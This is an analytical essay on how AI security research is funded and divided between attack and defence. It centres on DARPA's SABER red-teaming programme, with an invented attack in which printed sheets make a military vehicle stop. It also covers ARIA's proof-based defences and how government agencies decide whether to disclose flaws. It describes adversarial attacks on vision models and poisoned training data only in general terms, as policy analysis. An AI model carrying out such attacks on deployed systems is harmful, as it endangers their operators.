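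McDaniel and Koushanfar go further in their vision statement, blaming slow progress in security on too little offensive research. They call for it to receive as much funding as defensive research. Zhang, who studied published papers on AI security specifically, wants incentives to shift towards defence. Both views could be right, since security research in general might neglect attacks while AI security research neglects defences. McDaniel and Koushanfar also acknowledge that offensive research is a sensitive subject. They would require researchers to assess the risks of their projects, disclose weaknesses responsibly and obtain consent where appropriate.

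These arguments are good reasons to fund attack research, but they do little to justify a programme that funds nothing else. Google has engineers ready to act on what the hackers find, and Zhuo and colleagues see improved defences as the ultimate result of their attacking agents. In both cases, the benefit depends on someone having the money and responsibility to use the findings.

### The case for favouring protection

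A funder might instead prefer to pay for defence because it is harder to misuse, since it mostly helps the people who install it, while an attack tool helps anyone who gets hold of it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the general idea of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones "differential technological development", and it remains influential in AI policy. According to the Paris Peace Forum, more than a hundred researchers from thirteen countries met in Singapore in May 2026 and called for tools that shift the advantage towards defenders.

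ARIA argues more specifically that defenders' current disadvantage comes from how people write software and isn't inevitable. Defenders have to secure every way into a system because an attacker needs only one that works. A network attack sends a program input that makes it behave in a way its designers didn't intend. If engineers specify what the program may do and prove that it can do nothing else, there is no such input for an attacker to find.

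Such proofs have taken too much work for most software. The proof for seL4, the core of a highly secure operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. ARIA hopes that AI can do most of this work. It cites a benchmark of 12,504 specifications, where language models produced verified programs for 82 per cent of tasks in one programming language but only 27 per cent in another. Nobody has to trust the AI, because a small, separate program can check each proof.

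ARIA limits the claim to what it calls pure cyber, which excludes deceived employees, badly configured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels. It cites an estimate that pure cyber accounts for 30–40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks. The argument also depends on a precise specification. Engineers can specify which devices may join a network, but nobody can write down exactly which arrangements of pixels show a ditch. A proof could protect the computer that stores the vehicle's vision model from intruders without making the model better at recognising altered ground.

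Protection can also help the wrong people, as the example of the hardened enemy drone shows. This is a small drawback for software that everyone uses, such as a web browser. It matters more on a battlefield, where only a few countries may have the relevant technology.

### Why ARIA still pays for attacks

ARIA favours protection, but its programme also includes a red team. A proof shows only that software matches its specification, which may be incomplete. The engineers may also have overlooked a realistic attack or relied on a component that fails in use. ARIA therefore wants the red team to attack the assumptions behind a proof as well as the software.

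The work runs in eight-week cycles. The blue teams build and verify for six weeks, the red team attacks for one, and in the last week the blue teams study its report and choose their next target with ARIA. The red team must document its attempts and supply everything needed to reproduce a successful attack.

This connects attack and repair much more closely than SABER does, but the published cycle does not include a retest of the repaired system. The red team might come across the old weakness again if the blue team's next target builds on the previous one, but otherwise the repair could go untested.

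ARIA also requires the blue teams to publish their specifications and proofs, so that others can check what the teams claim to have protected. Defence research therefore doesn't always need the secrecy that surrounds attack research, and secrecy can make its claims less credible.

A programme that funded only defence would lose the independent attacks that provide much of the evidence that its protection works. Bad protection can be worse than none, because an operator who wrongly believes that a vehicle is safe from misleading patterns may send it along a route they would have avoided with an unprotected vehicle. The funder could leave attacks to another organisation, but only if that organisation has the money, the access and a reason to carry them out. An attack-only programme has the same problem when it leaves repairs to others.

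### Offensive projects and military projects

Some funders explicitly exclude attack work. When OpenAI, a private company, announced its Cybersecurity Grant Program in 2023, it said it would not consider offensive-security projects at that time. Those grants were mainly for using AI to defend computer systems, not for protecting AI models.

Limiting funding to civil research is different from leaving out attack or defence research, though people can easily confuse the two. The 2021 regulation that established Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme for 2021 to 2027, requires the programme's research to focus exclusively on civil applications. A separate European Defence Fund pays for military research. The European Commission has since proposed relaxing the civil-only rule for some work with both civil and military uses.

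A civil-use rule sorts projects by their intended application, so it does not by itself exclude research on attacks. Researchers could propose to mislead the cameras of a civilian driverless car to measure the car's safety, while a project to protect a military drone would be out of scope even though it is entirely defensive. The rule also does not control how results are used, since armies as well as car makers can read a published paper on misleading car cameras.

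The type of agency is an equally poor predictor of whether a funder leaves out defence or attack. The Paris Peace Forum reports that Canada's signals-intelligence agency and its research council jointly fund unclassified, publishable research on robust, secure and safe AI.

### How public money divides

Nobody appears to have a reliable total for public spending on attack and defence research in AI security. In July 2026, the Paris Peace Forum examined the related field of AI-enabled cyber risks and found no shared overview of what funders support. The figures it collected mix pledges, cumulative grants and multi-year programmes, so their sum would mean little. They also cover very broad purposes. For example, Italy earmarked up to €1 billion for AI and cybersecurity, and Canada's AI safety institute has a research programme of about 27 million Canadian dollars, but neither figure shows how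 much goes to attack research.

The white paper estimates that for every $400 invested each year in advancing AI, philanthropists spend about $1 on AI safety and security research. This suggests that such research is a small field compared with AI development, but the estimate does not cover public money or separate attack from defence.

Spending is easier to divide between attack and defence in individual programmes than across the whole field. SABER's known contracts, worth about $12.6 million, pay for attack research, while ARIA plans to spend 10–15 per cent of its £20 million on a red team. Two programmes can't represent the whole field, especially when some of the relevant work is secret. For instance, under an executive order of June 2026, the US National Security Agency tests the cyber capabilities of leading AI models in a classified process and shares the findings only as appropriate.

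Even with full access to the accounts, an auditor would have to make some debatable decisions about what counts as attack or defence. ARIA's red team does attack work to improve protection. The blue teams may also attack their own software while they build it, and their budgets would probably record that work as defence.

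## How do findings reach developers and operators, and where does a split stop them?

Making a vehicle safer after a successful attack takes a lot of work. DARPA has promised the vehicles' builders feedback from SABER but no money for repairs, so somebody outside the programme has to pay for most of that work.

In this invented example, the red team in SABER's second experiment lays printed sheets on a firm slope that the ground vehicle normally climbs easily. The vehicle stops at the bottom as if there were a ditch. The table shows who would then do what, and who would pay, in an attack-only programme like SABER and in a joint programme whose manager can fund both attack and defence work.

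| Step | Attack-only programme | Joint programme |
|---|---|---|
| Record the attack | Attackers, paid by the programme | Attackers and builders, paid by the programme |
| Release the record | The programme's security officials, at its expense | The same officials, and the manager can pay for a version that builders may read |
| Reproduce the failure | Builders, on their own budget | Builders with the attackers' help, paid by the programme |
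| Find the cause | Builders, on their own budget | Builders, paid by the programme |
| Choose what to change | Builders, within their own budget | Builders and the manager, within the programme's budget |
| Repair | Builders, on their own budget | Builders, paid by the programme |
| Retest | Nobody, unless a suitable test is already planned or someone else pays | Attackers, if the manager has kept money for it |
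| Field the repair | Builders and operator, usually at the operator's expense | The same |
| Warn operators meanwhile | Whoever has authority over the operators, at their own expense | The same |

Separating attack and defence research matters most in the steps from reproducing a failure to retesting its repair. The manager of a joint programme has the authority to fund all of these steps, but may still run out of money or forget the retest.

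### Recording the attack

A good record needs information from both sides. The red team knows what it printed, where it put the sheets and how bright the sun was. The builders have the vehicle's logs, which include the camera images, the map the software made from them and the speed it set.

DARPA told bidders that the blue teams would start supplying details of their vehicles when the programme began. During the experiments, the two sides do not exchange information, and the shared computer network at the test sites is for the red team. The two sides could still combine their records after the week, but the published rules don't assign anyone to do this or set a date for it.

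The red team may not know how reliably the sheets work, either. One bidder asked how DARPA weighed new and varied attacks against attacks that work repeatedly in different surroundings. DARPA said novelty was a heavy focus and repeatability would also be important. A builder would probably put repeatability first, because a vehicle that stopped once may have stopped for an unrelated reason.

### Permission to share it

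SABER's work takes place at three levels: unclassified, "controlled unclassified information" (sensitive but not secret), and Secret. Techniques classified above Secret are out of scope, which should make the findings easier to share than those of a more secret programme. A classification guide sets out which facts belong at which level. The guide is itself controlled, and Bastian offered it only to eligible organisations that asked for it. His diagram of the programme marks two "tear lines" between the teams, one for classified and one for controlled information. Information may cross a tear line only in a version fit for the people on the other side.

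These rules don't necessarily keep the finding from the vehicle's builders, since some of them will presumably have clearances. But the people who could explain the failure may work elsewhere, for example at the camera's manufacturer or in the university group that designed the vision model. DARPA requires universities on the red team to keep non-US citizens away from the classified work. A university that helped with repairs would probably face the same rule.

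DARPA also controls what contractors publish, because Bastian thinks the results are likely to reveal how military systems perform. A company that uses a similar vision model in farm tractors will learn about the printed sheets from SABER only if DARPA agrees.

A good argument for some of this secrecy is that repairs take time, and an attacker who learns of a weakness before the operator has installed the repair can use it. The repair itself can also reveal the weakness. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites a security researcher who used the language model GPT-4 to study the patches for a software flaw and write an attack on systems that didn't have them yet.

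A joint programme at the Secret level would have the same rules, but its manager could require the builders to have cleared engineers from the start, and could pay someone to write a less sensitive version of each finding for people without clearance. In SABER, the red team is best placed to write that version, but the benefit goes to a project with a different budget.

### Finding out why the vehicle stopped

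The builders now have to make the vehicle stop again, away from the test site. Replaying the recorded images through the software takes few resources, but it won't show what happens from a new angle or in different light. They need the sheets to test that. If the design is classified, even moving the sheets takes planning. One bidder pointed out to DARPA that the government must approve movements of classified material 30 days before an event. The contractor who designed the sheets could help, but Bastian's announcement doesn't list this among the contractors' tasks, and by then the contractor will be preparing for the next experiment.

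Once the engineers can make the vehicle stop again, they still need to find out why it stops. The vision model may have classified the sheets as a ditch, or it may have classified them correctly and the route planner may have a bug that makes it brake for any flat object. The engineers can test this by replacing the model's output with the correct answer and running the planner again. If the vehicle drives on, the fault is in the model or in something that feeds it, such as the camera. If it still stops, retraining the model would waste money.

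DARPA accepts both kinds of attack. It told a bidder that an attack could leave the AI's output correct, provided it disrupted the system's operation through a weakness in the code that uses the output. This makes sense for measuring risk, since the vehicle has stopped either way. It also means the red team can finish its work without knowing which part of the vehicle needs repair.

### Choosing a repair and testing it

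If the model is at fault, the engineers can retrain it on pictures of the sheets. If someone has poisoned the training data, the engineers need to remove the bad images before retraining, or the fault will come back. They might also fit a different camera, or change the planner so that it stops for a ditch only when the laser scanner detects one too. The planner change could protect the vehicle from patterns nobody has printed yet, but it would be dangerous if the scanner sometimes misses real ditches.

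These repairs vary in cost and may involve different suppliers. Changing the planner takes engineers' time, while a new camera means new hardware for every vehicle. A manager who can pay for any of them can choose the best one. A blue team with only its remaining budget will probably retrain the model on the sheets it was shown, which may do little against a different pattern.

SABER does offer a chance to retest some repairs, whether or not DARPA intended it. The experiments on the ground vehicle are months apart, so the builders could repair a weakness found in month 3 of the exercise in time for the red team to try the sheets again in month 6. The red team could not retest a repair for a weakness found in month 9, because it then moves on to the drone.

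### Fielding the repair and warning operators

Once the repair has passed its tests, someone has to install it on every vehicle, check that it hasn't made ordinary driving worse and tell the crews what has changed. If the vehicle is still a prototype, there may be no fleet to update, and the repair then has to be included in whatever product the army eventually buys, perhaps from a company that took no part in SABER.

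Operators need a warning long before that. They could be told that the vehicle may stop for flat objects on slopes, and that someone should be ready to take over driving. Such a warning doesn't need to include the printed design, so officials might release it more readily than the full finding.

SABER's government team is responsible for compiling lessons for other organisations, and the contractors package their final deliverables in months 23 and 24. If a finding from August 2026 went out only with those deliverables, operators would wait at least 16 months for it. DARPA's promised feedback could arrive much sooner, but it goes to the blue teams rather than to the soldiers who may use the vehicles.

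### The recipients DARPA named

DARPA named three intended recipients for SABER's results, none of which develops the vehicles: the Pentagon's test office, US Cyber Command and the Army's Threat Systems Management Office. It said there could be others.

The Threat Systems Management Office supplies simulated enemy equipment for tests and training. It could test whether the printed sheets also stop other vehicles. This would be valuable, but it would add findings without repairing anything.

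Cyber Command defends military networks and attacks those of opponents. It could look for intruders on the servers that store the vehicle's training images. It might also want to keep the attack secret for use against an enemy's vehicles.

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (the test office) is probably the best placed to get a fault repaired. It oversees the tests that show whether a weapon works in realistic conditions, and it reports to both the defence secretary and Congress, though it can't repair a vehicle itself. If printed sheets made a vehicle stop, the programme's managers would have to explain the failure to the people who control their funding.

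That office is now much smaller. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the fielding of systems.

A year later, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Remaining staff told GAO that they had been given more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They also lost access to test data for about two months, and cuts to secure workspace made it harder to oversee classified work. The workspace cuts could matter for SABER, whose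 findings may also be classified.

The cuts did not affect every speciality equally, as GAO's figures for authorised civilian positions show:

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| All areas, including the front office | 89 | 30 | 45 |

By January 2026 the office had kept almost all its positions for cyber specialists, but only about a quarter of those for land warfare. It may therefore have people who understand how an attacker got into the vehicle's computer, but few who can judge how the attack would affect a unit that relies on the vehicle. GAO did not examine SABER, so this is an inference from the general figures.

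The number of programmes the office oversees also fell, from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. In a letter released in August 2026, members of the congressional armed services committees asked Hegseth to reverse the cuts (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). They cite a GAO finding about a faster route that the Pentagon uses for prototypes and urgent purchases. As of February 2026, only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on that route were on the test office's oversight list. The Pentagon could well buy an autonomous vehicle this way, and the office might then never look at it.

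The letter also complains that the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July. Suppliers without a clearance could learn from those reports that a weapon had a serious weakness. The letter gives the office's earlier size as 126 civilian positions, well above the 89 in GAO's table, and doesn't explain the difference, but the cut was severe by either count.

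### A calculation of the losses

A finding has to survive every step, so moderate losses at each one can add up to a large loss overall. Suppose that a red team produces 100 findings. Officials release 70 per cent of them to the builders, who reproduce 80 per cent of those and repair half of what they reproduce. Operators then install 90 per cent of the repairs. These rates are invented, since nobody appears to have published real ones for SABER or a similar programme. The number of fielded repairs is:

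100 × 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.90 = 25.2

So three-quarters of the findings lead to no fielded repair, even though no single step loses more than half of what reaches it. The next table changes one rate at a time, with the results rounded:

| Invented scenario | Released | Reproduced | Repaired | Fielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting rates | 70 | 56 | 28 | 25 |
| 95% released | 95 | 76 | 38 | 34 |
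| 95% repaired | 70 | 56 | 53 | 48 |

Improving release adds nine fielded repairs, while improving repair adds almost 23, because the repair rate started lowest and had the most room to improve. In practice, declassifying a report may cost far less than fixing a vision model, so it could still make sense to improve release first.

The calculation assumes that all findings matter equally and that the steps are independent, and neither is likely to be true. Officials may hold back the most serious findings, so the 30 they withhold could matter more than the 70 they release. The calculation also leaves out the retest. If a fifth of the 25 repairs failed against a slightly different attack, only 20 would be worth having.

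### More findings than repairs

The best recent figures on repair come from ordinary software, where AI has made flaws much easier to find. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company and about 50 partners used its model Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in important software. By May 2026, Anthropic thought progress depended on how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch flaws, and no longer on finding them.

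Anthropic (2026) also keeps a public count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By 2 November 2026 it had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of those vulnerabilities, or about 12 per cent. The true share may be higher, because Anthropic may not hear of every patch. The share will probably also rise, since maintainers may have had little time to act on the latest reports.

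Anthropic sells the model that found these flaws, so some scepticism about how many it found and how serious they are is reasonable. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, thought there was "something fishy" about the data and objected that the company wouldn't release details. But he too noticed that almost nothing had been patched, and Anthropic has no obvious reason to understate how many flaws have been fixed.

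Repair can go much better than this. Murphy and Stone, writing in 2025 before Anthropic's thousands of reports, cite Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software. Google says that 96.9 per cent of the flaws the team reported were fixed within its 90-day deadline, including extensions. Murphy and Stone conclude that writing the fix isn't usually what limits security. The difference between the two figures would make sense if many of Project Zero's reports go to companies with security staff, while many of Anthropic's go to a few volunteers who suddenly have a backlog of reports.

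SABER is unlikely to overwhelm anyone with thousands of findings. Its builders may instead face a few findings that each take months of specialist work, because trained models are hard to patch. In either case, a funder who pays for more findings without checking who can handle them may only add to the backlog.

### Why repairs arrive late

A finished repair protects nobody until operators install it. Murphy and Stone describe "trailing-edge organizations" as those that spend little on security, employ few security staff and depend on old software. They cite a British government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Many of these businesses may have reasonably bet that nobody would bother to attack them. They tend to spend more only after an attack, and modernising their systems or hiring the right people may then take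 years.

Even with a security department, Equifax, an American credit agency, failed to act fully on a warning it received in March 2017 about a flaw in its website software. Its staff patched the systems they knew about within days but missed one old application. Attackers got in through that application in May and had taken records on about 148 million Americans by the time Equifax noticed at the end of July. Auditors had already told the company to keep an accurate inventory of its equipment. An army with several versions of the same vehicle would need a similar inventory to know which ones still had the old vision model.

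Some operators can't install a repair until a supplier provides it. When Heartbleed, a flaw in a widely used encryption library, was discovered in 2014, many web servers were easy to fix. But makers of industrial equipment had built the same library into their products, and their customers had to wait for each maker to produce and test an update. The updates took weeks, and never came if the maker had gone out of business. A vehicle whose research programme has ended could also go unrepaired if nobody has a contract to maintain its software.

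### Do companies act on published attacks?

Companies have little reason to publicise their defences, so it is difficult to find out whether they act on published attacks on AI models. Zhang suspects that this makes protection look scarcer than it is, since researchers publish the attacks but companies may keep their countermeasures private.

One of Zhang's examples is a 2024 review of ways to steal AI models that run on users' own devices. The reviewers knew of no defence in industry for several categories of theft. By Zhang's count, they cited 26 papers on defence and 30 on attack, so academics had proposed many defences, though not necessarily for the same categories. Companies either weren't using these defences or hadn't disclosed that they were.

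Developers may not use defences because they are expensive or take too much engineering work. Researchers can extract information about a model by measuring the physical behaviour of the chip it runs on with fairly ordinary laboratory equipment, but protecting the chip may require a new design. Another attack reconstructs private training data from the updates that participants exchange when they train a model together. Making those updates less precise can prevent this, but engineers have to tune the method for each system to keep the model useful.

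Zhang considers the objection that AI security needs better ways to put existing defences into practice, rather than more papers. Zhang accepts that this is part of the problem but replies that others can't learn what works from defences that companies keep private. The objection also applies to joint programmes. A funder could pay for attacks on the vehicle and for papers on how to resist them, and still leave the vehicle unchanged because nobody had money to build the defence into it.

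### When a risk estimate is enough

An operator can also benefit from knowing about a flaw that nobody fixes. Bastian lists an estimate of each system's operational risk among SABER's products, and Kitware expects its work to lead to better-informed risk assessments. DARPA hopes the military will buy and use AI systems that are "operationally risk-aware" as well as secure.

An army that knows about the printed sheets could respond without DARPA funding a repair. It could use the vehicle only on roads well behind the front, keep a remote driver ready to take over, or delay the purchase until the manufacturer solves the problem at its own expense. It might also learn that the sheets hardly ever work in real weather, and use the vehicle with more confidence than before.

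A warning also takes fewer steps than a repair. At the invented rates above, 70 of the 100 findings reach someone who could act on a warning, but only 25 lead to a fielded repair. Raising the release rate to 95 per cent would add 25 warnings but only nine repairs. These figures assume that the findings reach operators as well as builders, which SABER's published rules don't guarantee.

To be usable, the estimate also has to show a commander how much the vehicle slows down, on what ground and in what light. SABER's combined score for damage, time and cost doesn't show this. The estimate will also go out of date, perhaps as soon as someone retrains the model. A well-staffed test office could keep such estimates current and bring the worst ones to Congress's attention, so the cuts to that office weaken this argument too.

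Restrictions also make a system less useful. If the army keeps its vehicles off slopes because of the printed sheets, it loses the use of every slope, even if the enemy never prints a sheet. One such restriction may be tolerable, but with several the army might be better off using human drivers.

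## What happens when one agency both exploits and repairs weaknesses?

If the printed sheets that stop the American ground vehicle would also stop an enemy's, the army could keep the weakness secret and lay sheets where enemy vehicles are likely to pass. It could also tell the makers of such vehicles instead, so that they can repair the weakness.

Security agencies have for decades faced the choice between exploiting and repairing weaknesses in ordinary software. Some both attack and defend, including US Cyber Command, an intended recipient of SABER's results.

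### Why such agencies may prefer attack

The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that an agency responsible for both attack and defence would favour attack. He imagined the head of an American intelligence agency whose staff have found a new way to break into Windows 2000. Reporting it to Microsoft would protect 250 million Americans, while keeping it secret would allow operations against 400 million Europeans and 100 million Japanese. The agency would also get credit for its own successful operations, while its superiors would probably never hear of successful foreign attacks on American targets. Anderson expected the bias to be stronger in small countries, which have fewer citizens to protect and more foreigners to attack.

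Counting people is a crude way to compare the two sides, since a country that runs its banks, hospitals and army on vulnerable software has a lot to lose per citizen. The point about credit is more convincing, because it is easier to show the president a stolen document than an attack that was prevented.

Anderson also made a statistical argument. He supposed that Windows 2000 had a million bugs, and that each took a billion hours of testing to find on average. Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army, tests for 1,000 hours a year and finds about one bug. Brian, who protects the British Army's computers, benefits from 10 million hours of testing a year. Anderson says Brian finds 100,000 bugs in the first year and has a 10 per cent chance of having found Paddy's. Under Anderson's assumptions, the figures should be about 10,000 bugs and 1 per cent, which makes Brian's position even worse.

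This is bad for defenders, and it also gives an agency an excuse to keep the bugs it finds. If different testers usually find different bugs, the enemy probably won't find the one the agency is keeping, and repairing it would hardly reduce the enemy's supply of bugs. Anderson allowed for an exception, where a single fix removes many bugs together, as a new compiler might do for a whole family of memory errors. Defence researchers aim for fixes like that, and an agency that considers one flaw at a time may undervalue them.

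### The United States: both tasks in one agency

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and also protects sensitive American government systems. After Edward Snowden leaked details of its surveillance in 2013, President Obama appointed outside experts to review it. Their report, *Liberty and Security in a Changing World*, published that December, recommended making the NSA's defensive arm, the Information Assurance Directorate, a separate agency within the Pentagon. The experts worried that staff who had found a way into a system would resist a patch that locked them out. They also made much the same point as Anderson about credit, and thought companies would cooperate more readily with a defender that did no spying.

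The NSA instead merged the directorate with its spying arm in 2016, on the theory that attackers and defenders need the same technical knowledge and should share it. In 2019 it created a Cybersecurity Directorate, which made defence a visible unit again but kept it inside the agency. In 2023 the NSA announced an AI Security Center to help protect AI systems from attack and theft. An October 2026 press release from the NSA (2026) refers to a Super Intelligence Security Center, which may be the same centre under a new name.

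Two well-known cases suggest opposite answers. In the first, in January 2020, the NSA told Microsoft about a serious flaw in how Windows checks digital certificates, and let Microsoft name it as the source. The flaw would have been valuable to spies, so the case shows that the NSA can disclose a flaw even when it has reason to keep it secret.

EternalBlue was an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in Windows file sharing. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years, and had warned Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen the tool. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and a group called the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April. In May the WannaCry worm used it to spread around the world, including to English hospitals that hadn't installed the patch. So an agency that keeps a flaw secret has to worry that someone will steal its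 tool, as well as that others will find the flaw themselves.

### Britain: a defender inside the intelligence agency

Britain opened the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in 2016 as part of GCHQ, its signals-intelligence agency. The NCSC can draw on GCHQ's specialists, and a bank or hospital can get advice from people with access to secret intelligence about its attackers. The NCSC has its own name, chief executive and public role, so outsiders can deal with it more easily than with a secret department of GCHQ.

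The NCSC is nevertheless part of GCHQ, which also takes part in attacks. Since 2020, GCHQ has been a partner in the National Cyber Force, which carries out Britain's offensive cyber operations. Companies that report a flaw to the NCSC have to trust the rules on what the rest of GCHQ may do with it.

Like the NSA, the NCSC has disclosed at least one serious flaw. In 2019 Microsoft credited it with reporting BlueKeep, a Windows flaw that could have let a worm spread much as WannaCry did. But a few disclosures can't show how often an agency keeps such flaws secret.

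### France: separate agencies

ANSSI, France's cyber defence agency, has worked under the prime minister since 2009, through the secretariat for defence and national security. It does not spy or carry out attacks, which the foreign intelligence service and the armed forces do instead. In its 2018 strategic review of cyber defence, the French government contrasted this separation with the American and British model. It argued that companies and public bodies accept state help more easily when the people entering their networks have no intelligence role.

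The risk is that the defenders don't learn what the attackers know, so the same review set up regular coordination between the agencies. They can evidently cooperate when they want to. In April 2025, for example, the French foreign ministry publicly blamed Russian military intelligence for a series of attacks, and ANSSI published a technical report on the group responsible.

Separation removes the conflict from ANSSI, but the French state still has it. If the foreign intelligence service finds a flaw in a widely used program, someone has to decide whether to tell ANSSI and the program's maker. France does not appear to have published rules for that decision. An intelligence service that never has to consult a defender about the flaws it finds could easily keep more of them secret than the NSA does.

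Nobody appears to have measured which arrangement protects a country best, and a comparison would be difficult because the three countries differ in many other ways. The French arrangement is probably better for trust, and the other two for sharing expertise. All three need a procedure that makes someone weigh the reasons for and against keeping a flaw secret before an agency does so.

### How the US government decides

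The American procedure is the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). It applies to zero-days, which are flaws that the maker of the software doesn't know about and therefore hasn't patched. The government created the process in 2010, acknowledged it in 2014 and published a revised charter in 2017. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes the steps:

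1. The agency that finds a flaw sends a description to the secretariat and recommends disclosing or keeping it.
2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day.
3. Those agencies have five days to say whether either choice would affect their offensive or defensive work.
4. If the agencies disagree, the one that found the flaw can bring in experts to argue its case, and the board then votes.
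5. If the board decides on disclosure, the agency that found the flaw has seven business days to disclose it.
6. If the board keeps the flaw, it reconsiders every year. If the government learns that criminals or a foreign power are already using the flaw, members have one business day to decide whether to disclose it.

The board includes the CIA, Cyber Command and departments such as State, Energy and Homeland Security. The NSA, which has a large interest in the outcome, provides the secretariat and so has some influence over the paperwork.

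The 2017 charter lists questions for members to consider. The defensive questions are how widely people use the product, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, how much damage an attack would do, whether the maker can produce a patch and whether users will install it. Other questions are how useful the flaw is for intelligence, policing or military operations, and whether another method would work as well. Members should also consider the effects on American companies and relations with allies. The charter contains no formula for combining the answers.

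The board can disclose a flaw to everyone or keep it completely secret. It can also give information to selected organisations, restrict how the government may use the flaw, or let the maker know indirectly.

The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017) summarises an argument by Rob Joyce, then the White House's cybersecurity coordinator, for keeping some flaws secret. Joyce thought they could be needed against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked". This is reasonable as far as it goes, because a police force or army limited to weaknesses everyone had already patched wouldn't get into many well-run networks.

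### Exceptions and missing figures

According to Zero Day, agencies need not send the board flaws that they bought under a non-disclosure agreement or received from a foreign government under certain agreements, but they must still report these flaws to the board's chair. Andrew Crocker of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objected in Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* that such agreements are reportedly very common in this trade.

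The exception affects anyone who funds attack research. An earlier version of the policy, which EFF published (2015), also covered vulnerabilities that contractors discover. A government that pays for research may therefore have to submit the results to the process, but may avoid the process by buying a finished attack from a dealer. That seems backwards, because a dealer who demands secrecy may be selling the same attack to other customers.

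The government publishes little about these decisions. It used to claim that it disclosed more than 90 per cent of the flaws that went through the process, but it gave no totals. The law, reproduced on Congress.wiki, now requires an annual report to Congress with an unclassified appendix that gives the number of flaws disclosed and the number of those known to have been patched. The *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, lists 39 disclosures for the 2023 fiscal year. Of these flaws, 29 were new, and the government had considered the other ten in earlier years.

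If the 39 flaws made up more than 90 per cent of that year's decisions, the government kept at most four. But the old claim may not hold for 2023. The government may also still hold flaws from earlier years, and the appendix does not cover exempt flaws.

ODNI could not say how many of the 39 had been patched, because the intelligence agencies don't collect that information. This gap is surprising, since repair is the main reason to disclose a flaw. The board is supposed to consider whether users will install a patch, but apparently nobody later checks whether its predictions were right.

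ODNI does not appear to have released an appendix for any other year. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden, who published the 2023 appendix, complained to Zero Day that the public doesn't know how often offensive agencies outvote defensive ones. Good rules also don't guarantee that agencies will follow them. Michael Daniel, Obama's cybersecurity adviser, told Zero Day that between 2010 and 2013 only the NSA was reviewing the flaws it knew about, and that it did so internally.

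### The British process

GCHQ published an outline of its own process in 2018. A technical panel, with experts from the intelligence agencies and the NCSC, considers each flaw, assuming at first that GCHQ will disclose it. If the panel can't agree, the decision goes to an Equity Board, and difficult cases then go to an oversight committee chaired by the NCSC's chief executive. The decision depends on what can be done to fix the flaw, how badly the agencies need it, and how much danger it poses to Britain and its allies. GCHQ reconsiders any flaw it keeps at least once a year.

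There are exceptions here too, such as flaws in software that its maker no longer supports, since nobody would produce a patch. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, oversees the process, but GCHQ does not appear to publish yearly totals.

Having a defender as chair gives protection more weight than a simple vote among agencies might. But the chief executive still works inside GCHQ, so the arrangement depends on how far GCHQ's director respects that person's judgement.

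### A simple model of the choice

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows what the decision depends on. Suppose that keeping a flaw is worth B = 10 to the government and that an enemy's use of it would cost L = 40. The chance that the enemy finds the flaw is p. Keeping it is then worth

B − pL = 10 − 40p

If disclosure leads to a complete repair, the government loses the benefit and avoids the loss, so disclosure is worth 0. The government should disclose when 40p is greater than 10, that is, when p exceeds 0.25.

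Repairs are often incomplete. If repair removes a share r of the loss, disclosure is worth −(1 − r)pL, and the threshold becomes

p = B/(rL)

With r = 0.5, this gives 10/20, or 0.5. An agency should therefore keep more flaws when few people install patches. Repair rates are often poor. The Times Leader editorial *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature* cites a study in which companies fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws that attackers were known to be using. The government can improve r by helping users to install patches, so a low repair rate could equally be a reason to spend more on defence.

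Disclosure can also raise p, because attackers read patches and security notices. Suppose p rises to 0.9 after disclosure and repair removes half the loss. Disclosure is then worth −0.5 × 0.9 × 40 = −18, and the threshold rises to 0.7. The table shows the value of each choice:

| Chance p before disclosure | Keep | Disclose, full repair | Disclose, half the loss removed | Disclose, half removed and p rises to 0.9 |
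|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | 0 | −2 | −18 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | −5 | −18 |
| 0.5 | −10 | 0 | −10 | −18 |
| 0.75 | −20 | 0 | −15 | −18 |

Repair also has drawbacks. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) describes an outage of an internal NSA communications system while the agency was patching a flaw that researchers had found with a lot of help from AI. If repair work costs 4 in the example, the threshold with full repair rises from 0.25 to 0.35.

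The model leaves out quiet repair, an option that matters for SABER. Everyone who uses Windows gets the same patch, but an army can retrain the vision model in its own vehicles without telling anyone. It then keeps the benefit of 10 and reduces its losses. With p = 0.5 and a repair that removes half the loss, a quiet repair is worth 10 − 10 = 0, compared with −10 for either leaving the flaw unrepaired or disclosing it. A full quiet repair would be worth 10.

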